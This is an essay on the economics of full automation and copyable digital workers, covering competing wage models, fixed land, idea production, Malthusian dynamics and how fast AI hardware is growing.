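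Exact copying keeps new kinds of mind from appearing by accident, but it doesn't remove the differences that exist at the start. In the example of the million uploads, the population was transformed even though no upload changed its values, and less reliable copying would have slowed the transformation. Bostrom likewise argued that some people alive today would upload if they could, make many copies and happily give up leisure to get ahead. He could not think of a practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He also doubted that checking copies would be enough to prevent drift, since minds change as they learn and work with one another.

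Fixed goals would slow selection if there were no willing copiers at the start, or if the minds with fixed goals could also stop everyone else from copying. Assadi's hopeful case meets the second condition, because AI systems do most of the work, make the important decisions and enforce the law, all according to goals that some group of humans once chose. Those systems would in effect control reproduction worldwide, which takes much more than a reliable method of copying.

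### Copying as a strategy

Competition can also reward behavior without rewarding the values behind it. An upload who loves music can see that if she copies herself and saves now, her line will own more later. For two years she could spend only what it costs to keep herself running, put the rest of her income into copies, and then spend the proceeds on concerts.

Some writers on the long-run future argue that patient agents with almost any values would compete like this, so competition would weed out impatience but few other values. They often discuss this in the context of space settlement. Assadi describes the fear that settlers who use resources for anything except reproducing and claiming more space will gradually lose out to those who don't. But settlers who wanted happy worlds could expand at almost full speed and build those worlds once there was nothing left to claim. Expansion would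 eventually reach that point because the expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies permanently out of reach.

An upload economy has no such obvious end point, and if competition never eases, the concerts never take place. Hanson also expected values to shift with age and with extreme circumstances, so after a subjective century of contract law, the music lover's copies might not care much about music. They would also need to hold on to their savings among rivals who never stopped expanding.

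Even if patience solves all of this, it does not protect wages. The music lover's copies compete for jobs as hard as a workaholic's, and if ordinary people see the advantage of copying, far more than 1 upload in 1,000 will be willing to copy themselves. This reply therefore eases Bostrom's worry about values but makes Hanson's forecast about pay more likely.

### When a developer decides

When companies own the software, they decide whether to copy it, just as farmers decide how many cows to breed. A breed of cow spreads because it is profitable, whatever the cows would prefer. A single company willing to sell at close to running cost could supply a whole market if it had enough hardware. But there are far fewer capable developers than there would be uploads, so it is easier to imagine all the developers holding back, at least until a newcomer arrives.

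Selection in this case favors whatever buyers want. According to *Superintelligence 18*, AI minds might live much as slaves do, and selection might make them like it. One commenter there objected that emulations would inherit the human brain's strong resistance to working purely for someone else's benefit. Another replied that the employer might be the upload's own clan, in which case serving it would be much like helping close relatives.

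Software that developers build from scratch has no such inheritance, though training on human writing may give it something similar. Developers can choose its character directly instead of searching for a suitable person to scan. They could build in a taste for rest or play, but they would have to pay for the computing time it used, and a competitor who left it out could charge less.

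## What production models say about wages after full automation

Competition may push a digital worker's pay down to the cost of its hardware. Human workers earning the same pay would be poor only if it didn't cover food and shelter.

Wages can fall to subsistence for digital workers without doing so for humans, and vice versa. Suppose a digital lawyer runs on hardware that rents for $50 an hour and earns exactly $50 an hour. It has nothing left over, but a human who works equally fast also earns $50 and lives well. Now suppose the hardware rents for $2 an hour, the work pays $3, and a human needs $5 to live. The digital lawyer has a dollar left over, but the human can't live on the wage. Whether humans can live on their wages depends on the price of the compute that could replace them, relative to the price of food and shelter. Economists' models of full automation disagree mainly about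 this relative price.

### Compute sets the wage

Restrepo makes the optimistic case. His model assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that engineers know how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute. There may not be enough compute to do it all at first, but the supply grows without limit.

Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing unless the supply of that work grows too or its price rises without limit. Producing energy and feeding people are likely examples. Other work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, is supplementary, and the economy can grow without more of it. As compute becomes plentiful, firms automate every bottleneck, because a fixed number of human workers would otherwise limit growth.

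From then on, each extra unit of compute adds the same amount of output, which Restrepo calls A. A human wage can't exceed

A × compute needed to replace the person

where the compute is whatever it would take to do the most compute-intensive work that the person can do. If replacing a lawyer takes 10 units of compute and each unit earns $4 an hour, the lawyer can earn $40, because hiring her frees 10 units to earn $40 elsewhere. A digital lawyer also brings in $40 but owes all of it to whoever owns its 10 units. If the economy then builds a thousand times as much compute, A doesn't change, and neither does the lawyer's wage. People in supplementary work that firms never automate earn less than this ceiling, since firms would replace them if they cost more.

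Human pay therefore stops growing while output continues to grow. Once the economy has enough compute to replace the whole workforce, workers receive at most half of all income. With 99 times that amount of compute, they receive at most 1 percent.

Yet Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If 1 percent of workers, with a representative mix of skills, moved to a zone without AGI and worked the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. If that were more than they contribute to the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output, and an efficient economy would already have moved them. So their work in the AGI economy must be worth at least as much as it was before.

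### What the proof leaves out

In *Discussion*, a response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call this gain for workers "much less assured". The proof starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's workers already use computers. If average pay would be $25 an hour without computers and is $40 now, the proof guarantees only $25.

An average wage can also hide large losses for individual workers. In Restrepo's own account, workers earn extra while their skill is scarce, but their pay drops at once if compute is already plentiful when engineers learn to automate their last remaining task.

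A more serious problem is that the argument assumes workers in the imagined zone need only their own skills. Real workers would also need land, energy and materials, and have to bid against the AGI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument would not hold then, though he expects AGI to help increase the supply of land and energy. Thompson and colleagues note that doubling labour and compute may not double output if space and rare earth minerals remain limited.

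Something similar could happen with machinery. The blog post *wages under superintelligence* argues that if AI gets more out of every machine than people do, people won't be able to afford machines. They would have only what they could produce with their bare hands, even if the number of machines were growing quickly. A commenter replied that groups such as the Amish could keep their own economy. That would work for people who own their land, since they wouldn't have to outbid a data centre for it. But they would be living partly off the land's value, and someone who had to rent the same land might not earn enough to eat.

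The assumption that compute grows without limit could also fail, which would help workers. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if compute levels off, people keep part of any essential physical job that would take more compute to fully automate than exists. For example, if compute never exceeds 1,000 units and replacing every builder would take 1,500, firms can't fully automate construction.

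### Barnett's fixed land

Barnett adds an input that nobody can increase:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land or any other fixed factor. A now stands for the general level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs would double output. Once AGI can do any job, digital workers count as labour. Investors can add workers and capital but not land, so output grows by a smaller proportion than workers and capital do.

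In a competitive market, the wage equals labour's marginal product:

wage = a A L^(a−1) K^b W^c

Suppose a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, so that 60 percent of income goes to workers, 30 percent to owners of capital and 10 percent to landowners. If technology stays the same, wages change as follows:

| What expands | Wage after a 1,000-fold expansion | Expansion that cuts wages 20-fold |
|---|---|---|
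| Workers only | 6% of the original | 1,800-fold |
| Workers and capital | 50% of the original | 10 trillion-fold (10^13) |
| Workers, capital and land | unchanged | none |

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) puts the average return to labour at roughly 20 times subsistence needs. A 20-fold fall would therefore take the average wage in a rich country to about human subsistence.

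The world has about 3.5 billion workers. Ten trillion times as many, running on one watt each, would use about 200,000 times the power the Earth receives in sunlight. So on this formula, scarce land alone would not bring human wages on this planet down to subsistence if capital kept pace with the workforce. If capital didn't grow at all, 1,800 times as many workers would be enough to bring wages down that far. Barnett thinks a milder version of this could happen soon after AGI arrives, because manufacturers can expand computing hardware faster than builders can expand physical infrastructure.

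### How easily other inputs can replace land

The formula assumes that more workers and machines can always make up for a lack of land, so output on the same plot can grow a million-fold if enough of them work there. If land is harder to replace, wages fall much sooner than the formula predicts.

A more general formula shows by how much. Let X stand for workers and capital, growing together, and set both X and W to 1 at the start:

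Y = (0.9 X^(−r) + 0.1 W^(−r))^(−1/r)

Landowners again start with 10 percent of income. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 + r), measures how easily X can replace land. As r approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes the one above.

| Elasticity of substitution | Expansion of workers and capital that cuts wages 20-fold | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none (wages fall by at most 10%) | no limit |
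| 1 | 10 trillion-fold | no limit |
| 0.8 | 7,200-fold | 10,000 times the original |
| 0.5 | 36-fold | 10 times the original |

At an elasticity of 0.5, an economy with 36 times as many workers and machines produces only eight times as much, and landowners take 80 percent of the output.

The economist Philip Trammell considers land a weak constraint because natural resources now receive a small share of income. That is reasonable for an economy near its present size. But if the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs is below 1, land's share rises as the economy grows, so a small share today is weak evidence that land would not constrain an economy thousands of times larger.

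Nobody has measured how replaceable land would be at that scale. Korinek points out that high land prices have led to inventions that save land, such as skyscrapers, and might eventually lead machines to settle beyond Earth. He also thinks housing, energy and food could become more expensive relative to computers, robots and human labour, which would hurt anyone who lives on wages.

Cheap automated goods don't always push up the price of land, though. In the simple economy of *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), rents depend on how much people spend on automated goods in total. If the price of these goods halves and people buy 50 percent more, total spending on them drops by a quarter. People then have more money to bid for land, and rents rise. If people instead buy three times as much, they spend more on automated goods than before, and rents fall. The model covers bidding among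 consumers, whereas Barnett is concerned that computers will need the land, making food expensive to grow.

His odds of human wages falling below subsistence, 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100, are personal guesses rather than results of the formula. They allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human service, and reluctance to trust AGI with management and government. They also reflect his view that innovation may keep wages up for many years but can't continue forever. The 100-year forecast depends heavily on how easily land can be replaced, since the scale-up needed ranges from 36-fold to 10 trillion-fold in the table.

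### Wages that rise before they fall

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* was an earlier attempt to explain how machines could raise wages for generations and then lower them. In the model, each job makes the others more valuable. When computers take over a few jobs, the jobs people still do are worth more, and wages rise with output per person. People move into the work where their advantage over computers is greatest.

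At any time, some job is on the border between the two, and the wage is

human wage = what a computer earns × human advantage in the border job

If a computer earns $1 an hour and a person does the work of 30 computers in the border job, the person earns $30. As computers improve, the border shifts to jobs where people have a larger advantage, but each computer earns less because computers keep getting cheaper. If the human advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall almost as fast as the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, as in Hanson's example, it falls 20-fold in a little under nine years. If the human advantage grows without limit, and quickly enough, as only the last few jobs remain, wages can keep rising.

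Hanson and Restrepo both tie human pay to the earnings of compute, but they reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about returns to scale. In Restrepo's model, a new unit of compute is always as useful as the last, so its earnings level off. Hanson assumes diminishing returns, so investors keep adding computers until the last one barely pays for itself, and that break-even point falls as computers get cheaper. The exponents in his example add up to 0.77, so a thousand-fold expansion of every input would cut wages to about 20 percent of their original level, compared with 50 percent in the example with land. Output still grows by 45 percent a year, and humans can become richer if they keep their share of capital.

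In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much computation each requires and assume that machines can perform more difficult tasks over time. Automation lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks. It also makes investment more profitable, and the extra capital raises the value of the tasks that still need people. Whether wages rise or fall depends on whether automation or capital accumulation proceeds faster.

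Wages can fall suddenly as automation advances. In one illustration, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85 percent. Workers have lost all their scarcity value by the time machines can do 10 of every 11 tasks. If capital were 100 times as plentiful as labour, that point would not come until machines could do 99 percent of tasks.

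Korinek and Suh simulated four futures:

- If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages rise indefinitely, along with output growth of about 2 percent a year.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete.
- If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of human tasks, wages collapse but start to recover around year nine, once capital has caught up.

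They then added a fixed factor that receives 10 percent of income, the same share as land in the example above. Even with the slow automation of the first scenario, wages now peak after about ten years, and workers lose their scarcity value after 25 years. The fixed factor makes further investment less profitable, so capital stops growing while automation continues.

More recently, *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* found that income from labour can survive even as the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero. For this to happen, machines must make the remaining workers much more productive, or capital must accumulate fast enough.

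These models are better at showing when wages change direction than where they settle. Trammell argues that Korinek and Suh had no particular reason for how they set the wage level after full automation, and writes that Korinek confirmed this in discussion. Of the two adjustable numbers in their equation, they raised the one that describes how well capital can replace labour to its maximum and left the other unchanged. Holding a different combination of the two constant would fit today's economy just as well and could give almost any final wage.

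### Whether AI counts as labour or capital

A common objection to Barnett's argument is that AI is capital, not labour, because people buy and own chips, software and robots. Two centuries of added capital have raised wages. Trains needed fewer workers than wagons to move the same cargo, but people shipped far more cargo, and new industries created jobs that nobody had foreseen. On this view, AI will take over some jobs long before others, and people will move up to directing teams of digital workers.

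This account is plausible for partial automation, but a machine's effect on wages depends less on what economists call it than on whether it still needs a person. Power looms needed someone to tend them, whereas automatic telephone exchanges eliminated the operator's job.

Trammell does treat AI as capital and still finds that full automation could raise or lower wages. He assumes that capital becomes plentiful while technology does nothing extra to make human workers more productive:

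| Returns to scale | AI still complements people a little | AI replaces people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | could rise or fall | fall |
| Constant | rise | could rise or fall |
| Increasing | rise | rise |

According to Trammell, the common argument that no one will pay a decent wage for work a robot can do for a kilowatt-hour of electricity holds for a single trade but not necessarily for a whole economy. If only contract lawyers multiply, contract work becomes cheap relative to everything else. If every trade and all the equipment expand together, a kilowatt-hour can produce many valuable things and sells for a high price. The owner of the power plant becomes rich, but the human lawyer may earn as much as before. Wages across the whole economy would fall as they do in the single trade only if something like land were scarce.

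But wages can also fall without any scarce land. Suppose investors can put capital either into fully automated production or into tools for people. As automated production improves, they move money out of the tools. A farm owner, for example, might stop buying tractors that need drivers. In Trammell's equation for such an economy, if capital receives a third of the income in the sector that employs people, the wage is inversely proportional to the square root of the productivity of automated capital. Making that capital 400 times as productive cuts wages 20-fold, unless technology that helps workers also improves. To keep wages steady, that technology would have to improve at half the rate of automated capital.

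Barnett commented that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own, and that he found them fairly plausible.

### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in the work for which it gives up the least other output. This may well mean that humans will always have jobs, as people sometimes argue, but it doesn't determine what those jobs will pay.

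Suppose a digital worker costs $2 an hour and can review 100 contracts or answer 20 customer calls in that time. A human can review one contract or answer one call. The digital worker gives up five contracts for every call it answers, while the human gives up only one, so the human should answer calls. But competition among digital workers brings the price of a call down to 10 cents. The human therefore earns 10 cents an hour, which is more than the two cents that reviewing contracts would pay but not enough to buy food.

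Tabarrok defends the optimistic view with history. Workers have received 50 to 60 percent of national income for at least two centuries, even though machines took over most of the tasks that people did in 1800. The incomes of less skilled workers have also risen, despite competition from a growing number of people who are better than them at everything. A professor might be faster on an assembly line than the people who work there, but would have to give up teaching time to do it.

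That comparison depends on professors being scarce. Nobody can produce another professor for $2 an hour, but the owner of a digital worker can run a second copy on the assembly line whenever the work pays more than the hardware costs. One commenter told Tabarrok that comparative advantage guaranteed that he would have work, but not that he would earn enough to eat, and another thought Tabarrok had conceded the point. Korinek makes the same argument about horses, which still have a comparative advantage over people in some tasks but lost most of their economic value because of the combustion engine.

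Human wages are better protected where customers want a person to do the work. Chess engines beat every human player, but professional players still have jobs. Korinek lists sport, religious services, therapy and childcare among the areas where this demand could last, though he expects some of it to shrink as AI improves.

In an example from Hanson's model, labour's exponent starts at 0.25, and jobs that only humans can do might keep 0.05 of that 0.25. Average human pay would then drop to a fifth of its previous share of output per person. After that it would grow with the economy, and would regain its old level once output per person had increased fivefold. In that version of the model, the economy doubles every 27 months, so the recovery would take a little over five years.

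## Whether new ideas can outpace a copyable population

An extra worker lowers everyone else's pay a little, but may also discover something that makes the others more productive. A thousand farmers need a thousand ploughs but only one plough design. As the economist Michael Kremer pointed out in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the cost of inventing something doesn't depend on how many people will use it. A larger population can therefore support more inventors, and everyone can use what they invent.

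Digital workers would add to both sides of this race. Their numbers could grow very fast, and many of them could do research.

### The idea equation

Economists often describe research with an equation of this form:

growth rate of A = θ L^λ A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, as in Barnett's formula, L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is 0.75, it raises the rate by only 68 percent. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, doubling the level of technology makes the next 1 percent improvement take eight times as much research.

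If researchers are a fixed fraction of a population that grows at rate n, technology growth eventually settles at the rate λn/β. At that rate, the growing number of researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Scarce land pulls wages the other way. If landowners receive a share c of income and capital keeps pace with output, then every 1 percent increase in the workforce requires technology to improve by c percent just to keep wages level. So wages rise in the long run if

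λ/β > c

With λ = 1, β = 3 and c = 0.1, the left side is 0.33, so new ideas easily outpace population growth. A 1,000-fold increase in the workforce makes technology 10 times as productive. If capital receives 30 percent of income, as in the earlier examples, wages also rise 10-fold. Without new ideas, they would fall by 63 percent.

The condition for new ideas to outpace population doesn't depend on how fast the population grows. Faster copying crowds the land sooner, but it also adds researchers, and in the long run the two effects grow in proportion.

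### How hard ideas are to find

The value of 3 for β is close to a historical estimate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort in the United States with the growth it produced. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity was growing no faster, and each unit of effort was contributing only one forty-first as much to growth. Assuming λ = 1, they put β at 3.4 for the whole economy, and at very different values for particular industries:

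| Field | β | λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 |
| Whole US economy | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Soybean yields (higher estimate) | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Corn yields (higher estimate) | 7.2 | 0.14 |

Even the value for corn is above 0.1. Allowing for duplicated research changes the ratio λ/β little, because a lower λ also lowers the β that fits the same history. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, discussed below, uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which gives a ratio of 0.31.

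Kremer's own figures imply a much higher ratio of 2, because he took technology to be growing at 2 percent a year while the population of the leading economies grew at 1 percent. But the number of researchers was growing much faster than the population, because a rising share of people worked in research. That share can't rise forever, so the lower ratio is a safer guide to the long run.

Digital researchers might also duplicate one another's work more than human researchers do. A thousand copies of one chemist share the same training and habits of thought, and may all try the same experiment first. If β stays at 3 and land receives 10 percent of income, new ideas fail to keep pace with population growth once duplication pushes λ below 0.3. At λ = 0.3, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by only 23 percent.

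Subsistence pay seems unlikely to reduce emulations' inventiveness enough to offset their larger numbers, because employers would have every reason to give researchers the equipment they need. Kremer considered the effect of poverty on invention in human societies, using the same income shares of 60 percent for labour, 30 percent for capital and 10 percent for land. He found that a larger population would slow discovery only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the seventh power of income. For example, if a 128-fold increase in population halved everyone's income, each person's inventiveness would have to fall by a factor of more than 128 for total discovery to fall.

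### Why wages could fall first

Ideas take time to catch up when population growth suddenly accelerates. Suppose technology is growing by 1.5 percent a year, roughly the historical rate in the United States, when the workforce starts to double every month. Researchers remain a fixed share of workers, and capital keeps pace with output. With the same exponents as before, wages change as follows:

| Month | Workforce | Technology | Wage |
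|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.01 | 76% |
| 6 | 64 | 1.10 | 63% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2.9 | 136% |
| 18 | 262,000 | 11 | 530% |
| 24 | 16.8 million | 45 | 2,100% |

Wages fall for about six months, until the workforce is nearly 80 times its original size and discoveries arrive fast enough to offset the crowding. Wages return to their starting level after ten and a half months.

This assumes that laboratories keep up with the researchers and that firms adopt every discovery immediately. If new ideas had no effect in the first year, wages would fall by 70 percent by the end of that year. A one-year delay could cover much of Hanson's emulation era, which lasts only a year or two.

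New ideas could keep wages rising even if, as Hanson forecasts, the emulation economy grows mainly by adding workers. In this example, once technology reaches its steady growth rate, wages rise and output grows a third faster than the workforce. Added workers then account for three quarters of output growth, and higher output per worker accounts for the rest.

### When land is hard to replace

The condition λ/β > c treats land's share of income as constant. If workers and machines are poor substitutes for land, the share rises as they multiply, and each added worker also lowers wages by more than the share alone suggests. When workers and capital grow at the same rate, the condition becomes

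λ/β > land's share of income ÷ elasticity of substitution

Adding ideas to the earlier calculation, with λ/β at one third and technology at its steady rate from the start, gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Highest wage reached | Growth of workforce at that point | Growth that cuts wages 20-fold, without ideas | The same, with ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | – | 10 trillion-fold | never |
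| 0.8 | 175% of original | 115-fold | 7,200-fold | 2.4 million-fold |
| 0.5 | 104% of original | 1.8-fold | 36-fold | 85-fold |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the discoveries of a workforce 85 times as large delay the fall in wages by only a little over one doubling. Nobody knows how replaceable land would be in an economy that large, so the historical estimates of β cannot settle whether new ideas would outpace population growth.

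### Kremer's Malthusian answer

The workforce's growth rate has so far been an assumption set in advance. In a Malthusian economy, that rate depends on pay, so a discovery that raises pay also brings more workers.

Kremer's simplest model assumes that population adjusts instantly, so income per person stays at subsistence. A 1 percent improvement in technology then supports about 3 percent more people if land's share of income is a third, and about 10 percent more if land's share is 10 percent.

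But the larger population makes more discoveries, which support a still larger population. Population growth therefore speeds up while pay stays the same. Kremer tested this prediction against estimates of world population going back a million years. Growth was about 0.06 percent a year around AD 1 and about 2 percent in the 1960s. Over the whole period, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Kremer also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth.

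The pattern could not last. In 1960, three engineers extended the curve and calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, though Kremer presumed they were joking. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

In Kremer's fuller model, population growth has a maximum rate because people can have only so many children. As technology improves faster, population must grow faster to keep income down. Eventually people can't have children fast enough, and income rises. Families eventually respond to higher incomes by having fewer children, so population growth falls while income keeps rising.

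With land's share at 10 percent and population growth at its peak of 2 percent a year, technology had to improve by only 0.2 percent a year to raise human incomes. If manufacturers could build hardware fast enough for a digital workforce to double every month, technology would have to become 2.3 times as productive every year to raise the digital workers' pay.

The higher limit would prolong subsistence, but perhaps not by much. Suppose digital workers already earn only subsistence, technology is improving by 1.5 percent a year, and the exponents are the same as before. At first, the workforce needs to grow by only 15 percent a year to keep wages at subsistence. Its growth speeds up as more researchers join, as in Kremer's data. If hardware can double at most once a year, wages start to rise above subsistence after about seven and a half years. If hardware can double every month, that takes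 a little over nine years, and by then the workforce is much larger, having grown about 310-fold.

Hanson's emulation era is far shorter than nine years, so his forecast of near-subsistence pay could hold even if innovation eventually outpaced copying. It requires only that something, such as a shortage of infrastructure, pushes pay down early and that copying then keeps up with innovation until the era ends.

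### Who collects the gain

When human population growth reached its limit, workers could benefit because they had their own bodies, but a digital worker needs hardware that someone else may own.

In the example where the workforce doubles every month, wages at month 12 are 36 percent above their starting level. If a contract lawyer earned $40 an hour at the start, an hour of the same work brings in $54 by then. A human lawyer keeps the $54. But as long as factories can't keep up with demand for hardware, nearly all of a digital lawyer's $54 goes to the hardware owner, about $52 of it as scarcity rent.

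If hardware factories catch up with demand, rents fall, but the price of legal work also falls because more copies enter the trade. Digital lawyers gain from new ideas only if they own hardware or something prevents others from making more copies.

The kind of discovery also matters. A better way to draft contracts raises the value of a digital lawyer's hour. A chip that runs the same lawyer at half the cost lowers her subsistence wage from $2 to $1, so investors can profit from adding copies at wages that were previously too low. Bloom and colleagues estimate that each improvement in computer chips makes the next one only slightly harder to find. But these improvements also make it cheaper to produce competitors to existing digital workers.

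Better software can have the same effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two benefits of progress in AI. Efficiency gives more research work from each unit of compute, while capability reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. A gain in efficiency acts like population growth, since the same chips can do the work of more researchers. If it applies to ordinary jobs too, it adds to the supply of labour as well as the supply of ideas.

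### When AI does the research

Restrepo extends his model to an economy in which compute can do all scientific work. Technology follows the idea equation, with compute replacing researchers and λ equal to 1. If compute grows at rate g, technology grows at g/β and output at g(1 + 1/β). If β is 3 and compute grows by 30 percent a year, technology grows by 10 percent a year and output by 40 percent.

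In Restrepo's basic model, human wages stop growing. If AI does science, his equations imply that wages keep rising, by 10 percent a year in this example. A worker is still worth only the compute needed to replace her, but each unit of compute produces more every year. Labour's share of income still falls towards zero because the amount of compute grows too. If land received 10 percent of income, wages would grow by about 7 percent a year instead of 10.

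An efficient economy would put much of its compute into research. Under Restrepo's formula, science would receive a quarter of all compute in the long run when β is 3, assuming people value future consumption as highly as present consumption and value each additional 1 percent of consumption equally. The share would be higher during the transition.

Growth in this model is fast but steady because Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a constant rate regardless of output. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) assume that higher output funds more research and that progress in one field can speed up progress in others. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors, and output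 approaches infinity within six years. No real economy can produce infinite output, so some limit outside the model would stop this growth first.

Explosive growth doesn't guarantee high pay. The money that funds more digital researchers can also fund more digital lawyers, so new ideas and the digital population both grow faster.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates how much technology would improve if the effective number of researchers grew fivefold each year for a decade. Under its version of the idea equation, technology would become about 50 times as productive, a gain that would otherwise take more than 300 years. If the whole workforce grew at the same rate and land had a 10 percent share of income, crowding would offset only a fivefold improvement, leaving most of the gain to raise output per worker.

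The newest estimates suggest that ideas about AI are easier to find than ideas in general. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the equivalent of λ/β for AI algorithms at about 1, more than three times the figure for the US economy. They note that each year the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen to about a third, while research staff and computing for experiments have each roughly tripled. Other estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would put the ratio between about 0.4 and 2.1.

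Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no more staff or hardware. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. For progress to keep accelerating, each extra point would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after a gain of 16 points since early 2025. That works out at 9 percent a point, which Cunningham and colleagues consider an overestimate. The feedback from better AI to faster research was therefore not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

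A high return to research on algorithms may not raise wages much in other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimizing code, from the broad abilities that raise output across the economy. Progress could speed up in tasks where a computer can check the answer and remain slow in medicine or construction.

Research also requires work other than thinking, such as running experiments. Jones (2025) models how AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If experiments take a third of the time in a drug project and AI speeds up only the rest, the project can't run more than three times as fast, however many digital chemists join it.

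Building more workers may run into fewer such obstacles. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These figures are judgments, but they fit Hanson's expectation that added workers will contribute more to growth than new ideas will.

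### Physical limits

Productivity can't grow forever. Barnett calculates that growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Hanson calculates that economic growth at the rates of the past century would multiply output by about 10^3000 in a million years.

An economy in which ideas easily outpace copying would also run out of ideas sooner. When the workforce doubles every month and λ/β is one third, technology eventually becomes 16 times as productive every year. At that rate, it would reach Barnett's impossible factor in 107 years.

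Barnett therefore expects wages to fall in the end, even if innovation raises them for many years first.

Settling space would help only for a while. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume that settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time. A thousand years after they set out, that volume is growing by no more than 0.3 percent a year, and after 10,000 years by no more than 0.03 percent. Once innovation has stopped, any population that grows faster than these rates, as human populations often have, will have less space and energy per worker every year.

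How long past discoveries would keep wages up again depends on how well workers and machines can replace land. Suppose technology improves a million-fold and then stops. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, workers and capital would have to grow 10^73-fold, more than any planet could hold, to bring wages down to a twentieth of today's level. If it is 0.5, they would have to grow only 45,000-fold, which is between 15 and 16 doublings.

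The lower elasticity must eventually be more accurate, because even the most efficient digital worker needs some energy and space. Once all the available energy is in use, a new copy can run only on power that another worker gives up. If anyone may still make copies, competition for that power will raise its price until a worker's pay covers nothing else.

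## How fast wages would fall as hardware is built

An AI company can copy a digital lawyer in seconds, but every running copy needs its own share of chips, power and cooling. Any forecast that a digital workforce will double every month is therefore a forecast about factories. If the workforce has to grow m-fold before wages reach a given level, the time this takes is

T = ln(m) / ln(growth factor)

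where the growth factor is the number by which the workforce multiplies in each period. For a 1,000-fold increase, T is about 6 years if computing capacity triples every year, 26 years if it grows by 30 percent a year, and 10 months if it doubles every month.

An error in m changes the wait less than an error in the growth rate does. If wages fall only after capacity grows 10,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold, the wait is a third longer. If capacity grows by 30 percent a year instead of tripling each year, the wait is about four times as long.

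### Two clocks

Digital and human workers would reach subsistence wages at very different times. Suppose 1,000 human contract lawyers earn $40 an hour when the first ten digital lawyers arrive. The digital lawyers work at human speed, cost $2 an hour to run and triple in number every year. The elasticity of demand for legal work is 1.5, as in the earlier example, and all the human lawyers keep working.

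| Year | Digital lawyers | Pay per hour | Scarcity rent to hardware owner | Left for the digital lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $39.74 | $37.74 | $0 |
| 2 | 90 | $37.77 | $35.77 | $0 |
| 4 | 810 | $26.93 | $24.93 | $0 |
| 6 | 7,290 | $9.77 | $7.77 | $0 |
| 8 | 65,610 | $2.43 | $0.43 | $0 |

The last column is zero from the first day because copies competing for scarce hardware bid its rent up to everything they earn.

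The human lawyers' pay hardly falls for the first two years. After four years they still earn two thirds of their old pay, but over the next two years they lose most of the rest. Pay reaches $2 after about 8.3 years, when there are roughly 8,800 times as many digital lawyers as at the start. So steady wages early in a build-out would be poor evidence that wages will stay steady later.

### How fast AI hardware is growing

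The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. That growth is probably slowing. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI puts its growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will slow towards it, and a 1,000-fold increase will take about seven and a half years.

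Chips also have to be installed before they can be used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, and that about 16 million of those were in operation, assuming installation takes three months.

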